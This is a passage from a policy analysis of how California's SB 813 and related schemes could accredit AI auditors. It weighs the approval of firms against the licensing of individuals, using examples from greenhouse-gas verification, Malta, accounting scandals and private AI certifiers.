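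Courts may require stronger procedural protections if auditors need approval to work. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the present framework as voluntary, so an auditor without IVO status can still find clients. Under the licensing scheme that the state's advisers recommended in November, an auditor who was refused a licence could not carry out compulsory audits, and losing a licence would resemble losing a livelihood. Legislators who take up that scheme could add requirements for written reasons and a right of appeal at the same time.

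Dropping the proposed commission also made the process less open. California's open-meetings law would have required a commission to hold most discussions in public, but it does not apply to a secretary deciding alone. The state already lists other reports that the Government Operations Agency owes legislators, such as the one on CalCompute in *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, so it will probably list the agency's report on the working groups' findings too. But SB 813 sets no deadline for that report, so the agency could publish the criteria first.

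### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the June draft of SB 813 did not specify whether the commission's standards had to go through ordinary rulemaking. The Chamber warned that "quasi-regulatory standards may be developed outside of established administrative safeguards", including public comment and judicial review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) suggested that the bill's author might tie the adoption of standards to ordinary rulemaking. Legislators instead removed the commission and its duty to write safety standards from the bill.

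An audit can count in a lawsuit if it followed a standard "identified" under SB 813, but the law does not specify how the agency identifies one. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) raised this problem the day after the August amendments. If a working group's report mentions five standards favourably and the agency's criteria mention two of them, a company sued over harm from its AI system might argue that an audit under any of the five should count. The Alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in how courts treat such audits, but its complaint is fair. The agency could address it by publishing a dated list of identified standards, with its reasons for including each one.

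The criteria for approving IVOs probably already have to go through ordinary rulemaking. California's Administrative Procedure Act covers nearly any general standard that a state agency adopts to carry out a law. A later statute can create an exemption only expressly, and SB 813 contains no such exemption. State lawyers call rules that evade the process "underground regulations", and courts can refuse to enforce them. The agency might argue that criteria for a voluntary designation are only guidance, or point out that AB 1405 expressly mentions rulemaking while SB 813 does not. Both arguments look weak, because an auditor that fails the criteria cannot become an IVO.

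Rulemaking would require the agency to publish a draft with its reasons, take comments for at least 45 days and respond to the objections. The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to check the rule for clarity, necessity and legal authority. To meet the criteria's deadline of 1 May 2027, the agency would have to publish the draft by about the beginning of February, only a few weeks after Becerra becomes governor. It would have to publish earlier if it wanted time to read the comments.

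Public comment is also open to capture. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that businesses submitted most of the comments on the federal rules it sampled, and that agencies tended to move towards what business wanted. Developers could flood the agency with objections that it must answer. Even so, it is better for them to argue in public, where independent evaluators could reply, than only in a working group. Rulemaking covers only the general criteria, so the agency would still need a separate duty to explain each decision about an auditor.

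### Secrets in the record

SB 813 lets an IVO redact the annual report it submits, so the agency may receive only the redacted version. The IVO must keep the redacted material for five years, but the law gives the agency no express right to inspect it. An IVO could redact a new source of funding as a trade secret, and the officials who check its independence might not learn who was funding it.

The IVO has to describe and justify a redaction only in a "published version" of the document, and SB 813 does not require a published version. AB 1405 lets an ordinary auditor redact trade secrets from the operating procedure it files without explaining the redactions. The agency can partly fix this by making access to unredacted records a condition of IVO status.

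Most of what the public needs in a statement of reasons is not secret. The accreditor can disclose that an auditor found two of six planted faults without describing the faults, which it may want to use again. It can disclose that an auditor left confidential files on an unprotected server without naming the server until it is secure. Publishing an auditor's income from each developer, its staff's former employers and its record in repeated tests may be embarrassing, but it would not help anyone steal a model.

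If a decision depended on confidential information, the accreditor could write a full explanation for the applicant and the appeal body and a shorter one for the public. If the information included a developer's trade secrets, the applicant's lawyer or an independent expert could read the full version under a confidentiality order. Without such access, a developer could accuse an auditor of mishandling its secrets and then prevent the auditor from answering by keeping the relevant files secret.

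## Should approval attach to people or to firms?

When an accreditor removes a bad auditor, it has to decide whose approval to withdraw. If only the firm loses approval, the people who ran the weak tests can join a rival the next day. If only the lead auditor loses approval, the managers who told her to hurry keep their jobs and can assign the next audit to someone else.

The two kinds of approval also rest on different evidence. A person can take an exam, show a record of past audits and look for faults planted in a test model. Her approval and any bad record follow her between employers. But an accreditor has to ask the firm who funds it, how well it protects developers' secrets and whether a second expert will review each audit, because an individual auditor may not know the first two and cannot promise the third. A firm can also employ specialists in biological weapons, cyberattacks and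 internal controls, while few people know enough to audit all three.

A firm can get round individual approval by hiring one approved person to sign work that others did. In the United States, where states license engineers individually, sealing drawings that the engineer neither prepared nor supervised is called "plan stamping". An accreditor of AI auditors could check time sheets for signs of a similar practice. If one lead auditor signed 12 audits in a year of 1,800 working hours, she spent an average of at most 150 hours on each, and the accreditor could ask who made the main judgements.

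Firm approval has the opposite weakness. Suppose a firm wins approval in January because it employs three specialists in biological risk, and all three leave in March. Unless somebody tells the accreditor, the firm can go on selling audits of biological risk until its approval comes up for renewal.

A personal licence gives an auditor a reason to resist pressure from her employer to sign a bad report, since she could lose the licence for signing. But her employer can take her off the audit. Carl Bass, a partner in Arthur Andersen's group of technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron. He kept his licence, but it did not protect Enron's shareholders. Only an accreditor with power over the firm could have punished Andersen for removing him.

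### California's greenhouse-gas verifiers

California has accredited both firms and individuals for over fifteen years. Large emitters, such as refineries and cement plants, must report their greenhouse-gas emissions every year and hire an outside firm to check the report. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) accredits these firms, which it calls verification bodies, and separately accredits the people who do the checking. According to CARB's *Mandatory GHG Reporting*, only accredited firms may sell the service, but they can use outside accredited individuals as subcontractors.

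Individual accreditations, such as the one in CARB's *Executive Order H-24-145* (2024), depend mainly on exams. CARB's *MRR Application for Accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2019) sets out the criteria for firms, which concern staffing, insurance and conflicts of interest.

| | Individual lead verifier | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A general exam, plus specialist exams in areas such as oil and gas | At least two accredited lead verifiers, at least five full-time staff in total, and a training policy |
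| Conflicts of interest | Discloses them through the firm | Written policy, organization chart and a list of the services it sells |
| Past trouble | CARB can revoke the accreditation | Lists court cases and official actions from the previous five years |
| Insurance | No separate requirement | At least $4 million of professional liability cover |
| Length of accreditation | Three years | Three years |

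An ordinary verifier can become a lead after two years' service and at least three verifications, according to CARB's *MRR Verification Training FAQ* (2024).

CARB's rules partly address the problem of departing experts. A firm that falls below the minimum staffing must tell CARB within 30 days, and may ask for extra time to hire. Seven of the 30 firms on CARB's July 2026 list have only two accredited verifiers, so a single resignation would put any of them below the minimum. One of the seven was itself still awaiting accreditation. Eighteen of the 30 firms have somebody accredited to check industrial processes such as making cement or steel, and ten of those have only one such specialist.

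CARB has also made replacements hard to find. It held accreditation training in November 2020 and February 2024, and will next hold it in February 2027. A firm that lost a lead verifier in the spring of 2024 could promote somebody or hire from a competitor, but could not train a newcomer for almost three years. The staffing rule therefore gives a small firm a reason to keep a careless lead verifier. An AI accreditor that copied the rule would need to offer its exam several times a year.

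The conflict rules cover both the firm and its people. CARB's form *Verification Body Conflict of Interest* (2019) asks whether the firm and its client have shared managers or directors in the past five years, or whether senior managers have moved between them. For a related programme on low-carbon fuels, the California Code of Regulations has since August 2023 barred a firm from doing the verification if the firm or anyone on the team has sold the client any of a list of other services in the past five years.

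Rotation rules can also apply to both people and firms. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Verification of Emissions Data Reports* (2024), an emitter may use the same firm or the same verifier for six consecutive years, and must then wait three years before using them again. Emitters can often choose a lighter check in some years, but not in the year they change firms, when the extra work helps the new verifier learn what the old one knew.

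In the fuel programme, a client can't get round the six-year limit by following a friendly verifier to a new firm (CARB, 2025). If she has checked the client's reports for four years at one firm and continues without a break at another, she and the second firm must both stop two years later. The second firm can work with the client for the full six years only if it keeps her off that client's team for at least three years. CARB can enforce this because it accredits both verifiers and firms and can match one to the other. An AI accreditor that registered only firms would have to reconstruct this history from staff lists.

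Other parts of the scheme would be harder to copy. Verifiers check reported emissions against methods written into the regulations, so it is fairly clear what an exam should cover. Frontier AI has no agreed methods. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that fewer than 5% of the documents it reviewed on AI audits referred to an established standard or certification. Requiring at least five full-time staff and $4 million of insurance would exclude most university researchers, unless they could join a larger firm's team as CARB's subcontractors do. Emitters still choose and pay their verifiers, so CARB's scheme does not remove the main reason for leniency.

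### Malta's subject experts

Malta approves firms based on the skills of the people in them. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's scheme for certifying AI systems, which is voluntary unless another regulator requires certification. The authority approves "systems auditors", which qualify through the combined skills of their subject experts in IT auditing, cybersecurity and AI. These experts do most of the auditing and must keep up their training. The authority's chairman and chief executive and two people at KPMG in Malta are among the paper's authors, so this is an account by insiders.

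A company that wants a certificate for a system appoints an approved auditor and tells the authority, which checks that the auditor has the right skills for that system. The auditor reviews the system's code and how the company runs it, then reports to the authority, which decides whether to issue the certificate.

Malta's check before each audit has one advantage over California's approach. If an expert has left the firm, the authority can notice before the firm starts work that needs her. The check would suit frontier AI, where there will be few audits a year and each may need different specialists. But Malta's experts have no accreditation of their own. An expert who resigned because her employer had softened a report would lose her standing as an auditor until another approved firm hired her, whereas a Californian verifier would keep hers. A scheme for AI could give the lead auditor a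 personal accreditation and have the accreditor check the rest of the team before each audit.

### Do individual auditors differ?

Accrediting individuals is worthwhile only if audit quality depends on who at a firm does the audit. Gul, Wu and Yang (2013), in *Do Individual Auditors Affect Audit Quality?*, were able to test this in China because individual accountants sign audit reports there. They studied about 800 accountants and found significant differences in audit quality between them, at both large and small firms. Education, rank and experience at a big international firm explained some of the variation. An accreditor could therefore learn something from an auditor's CV, but would learn more from a record of completed audits.

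Such a record seems to have some predictive value. Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015), in *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter?*, studied Swedish audit partners' warnings that companies might not stay in business. Partners who were lenient or strict in giving these warnings tended to remain so over time and across clients.

The workplace matters too. Francis and Michas (2013), in *The Contagion Effect of Low-Quality Audits*, studied local offices of American audit firms. When an office had missed a serious error in one client's accounts, its other audits also tended to be worse, for up to five years. The cause might be a bad manager, a shared habit or a few weak partners. In any of these cases, removing one partner might not fix the main problem, and an accreditor that looked only at the firm's national average might never find the office.

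A cheaper reform is to make the lead auditor sign the report. Britain began to require this for financial years starting in April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that British companies' accounts then showed fewer signs of manipulation, auditors expressed reservations more often, and audit fees rose. But the change came during a financial crisis, which could have made auditors more cautious anyway. The study used companies in other countries for comparison, which helps, but the crisis affected countries differently.

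Later results are less encouraging. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no improvement in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced signatures. The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner on a public form, but the partner does not have to personally sign the report. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the affected audits with several unaffected groups and found little evidence that quality or fees had changed. *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?* (Doxey, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that investors reacted to the names.

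American partners already faced inspections and lawsuits, and their clients knew who they were, so publishing their names may have added little. AI auditors have no inspectors yet, so a signature could matter more to them. Even so, the evidence for signatures is weaker than Brundage and colleagues suggest in recommending them. A name is probably most useful for letting an accreditor that finds a bad report look up the lead auditor's other work.

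### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In March 2002, the US Justice Department charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. Andersen had about 85,000 employees worldwide, including 28,000 in the United States, and most had never worked on Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen's audit business no longer existed.

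Andersen's collapse also reduced the world's five largest accounting firms to four, and most of its public clients went to the survivors. If *n* firms of equal size share a market, removing one increases the work of each of the others by 1/(*n* − 1). The increase is 25% with five firms, 33% with four and 50% with three. The remaining firms know that each removal makes the next one harder to carry out.

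In 2005, prosecutors had to decide whether to seek the conviction of a whole firm after KPMG admitted that it had helped clients evade tax with fraudulent shelters. They agreed to defer the criminal charge, and KPMG paid $456 million. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers. He was right, but the same is true of any large firm, so his argument would give every large firm a defence against conviction.

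Even a short suspension can put a firm out of business. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, an affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers, for two months over its part in a fraud at the cosmetics maker Kanebo. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left. It closed the following year. A specialist AI evaluator with three or four clients might not survive the loss of one.

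Germany's audit regulator imposed a less drastic penalty after the payments company Wirecard collapsed. In 2023 it fined Wirecard's audit firm, EY, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking new audit clients among listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors. EY could keep its existing clients, so they did not all need new auditors at once. Kalkar and colleagues have proposed a similar ban on new work for AI auditors with serious failures.

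Individual accreditation can make it easier to remove a whole firm. After Andersen's collapse, many of its partners took their clients to other firms, which preserved much of its capacity to do audits. If AI auditors held personal accreditations, the honest staff of a removed firm could start work elsewhere without applying again. The public would lose less auditing capacity, so an accreditor could threaten removal more convincingly. The accreditor would still need to check who was responsible for the misconduct, or those people could regroup under a new name.

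Punishing only individuals would encourage firms to find a scapegoat. If three lead auditors at one firm each skipped the same test in the same year, the cause would probably be too little time or an instruction from above, not carelessness. An accreditor with power only over individuals could suspend all three, but it could not stop the firm from hiring three more.

### Where the AI rules stand

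GovBuddy's text of SB 813 defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation", so one expert working alone could apply to become an IVO. The criteria mostly suit firms, though, because California's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant employs or engages enough experts. SB 813 does not require an IVO to name a lead auditor, or require that person to get separate approval.

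An IVO has to report changes to its application only once a year. If its only cybersecurity expert left a week after one report, the agency might not learn of it for almost twelve months, whereas CARB allows 30 days. The agency could probably fix this by making prompt notice a condition of designation and requiring applicants to list the people their application depends on.

Illinois, by contrast, requires the lead auditor to sign each report but has no register of approved people or firms. An official who doubted a signature could look up the auditor's other work only if the auditor had signed other Illinois reports.

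Brundage and colleagues would begin by credentialing individuals. Their basic credential would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and a firm's accreditation would depend partly on how many of its staff held credentials. People without a credential could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let newcomers gain experience. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academics for part-time audit work, since universities have many people with the right technical skills.

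Approving individuals would admit people whom a test designed for firms might exclude. *Outsider Oversight* argues that certification should be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. A journalist who had exposed a biased algorithm could pass an exam, but she probably couldn't employ the five people that a rule like CARB's requires.

Industry groups also favor certified professionals. In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups said that auditors should have certification confirming their credentials and face legal consequences for misconduct. Hardly any such certification existed at the time.

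Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying professionals, certifying audit processes and accrediting the firms that sell audits in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. It also preferred to certify professionals first, partly because accrediting firms requires agreed standards that AI still lacks. The department planned to convene a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need.

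An exam also needs agreed content, so the lack of standards is a problem for both approaches. Starting with individuals also leaves firms' funding and conflicts of interest unexamined at first. A firm that depended on one developer for most of its income could advertise its certified staff, and customers might assume that somebody had checked the firm too.

### Who certifies AI auditors now

Private organizations are accrediting AI auditors without waiting for governments. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025, and accredits firms to audit against it. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first accredited firm. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, received provisional accreditation in the summer. It received full accreditation in November after AIUC watched it audit a customer-service company, which is a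 much better test than reading an application.

However, AIUC also runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. As an insurer, it would lose money if a bad agent passed, which gives it a reason to be strict. But it also benefits when more companies want its certificate. An auditor who thought AIUC's tests were too easy would have to criticize the company that could end its accreditation.

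The labels can also mislead. CREST, a nonprofit for the cybersecurity industry, has accredited ten firms for "AI-enabled penetration testing", according to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* (2026). The accreditation covers how the firms use AI to look for weaknesses in a customer's computer systems. It does not show that they can test an AI model. CREST launched a separate accreditation for that in August.

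Certificates for individuals vary widely in difficulty. CertiProf, which also provides training through partner companies, offers one for lead auditors of AI management systems, based on ISO/IEC 42001. Candidates answer 40 multiple-choice questions in an hour. A pass is reasonable evidence that a candidate has studied the standard, but weak evidence that she could lead an audit.

In November 2026, EC-Council (2026) launched a more practical course and certificate in which candidates audit a fictional company. It also sells the official training, but people with a recognized credential or equivalent experience can take the exam without it. This alternative route matters because ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organizations that certify people, treats offering both training and certification as a threat to impartiality, since the certifier has a reason to pass its own students. ISACA, an association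 of IT auditors, also sells preparation courses for its certificate in AI auditing, which is open only to people who already have an audit qualification.

Semafor reported that the heads of two audit firms, BABL AI and Eticas, were among the founders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, which planned its own certificate. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, argued that people who write standards often forget the auditors who have to apply them. Practising auditors know what the job requires, but they would also be setting the entry test for future competitors. An outside examiner could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the pass mark and publishing the share of candidates who fail.

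The certificates from CertiProf and EC-Council mainly cover company policies and controls, so they could help qualify someone for an Illinois audit. An accreditor would still have to set its own practical test for people who judge whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.
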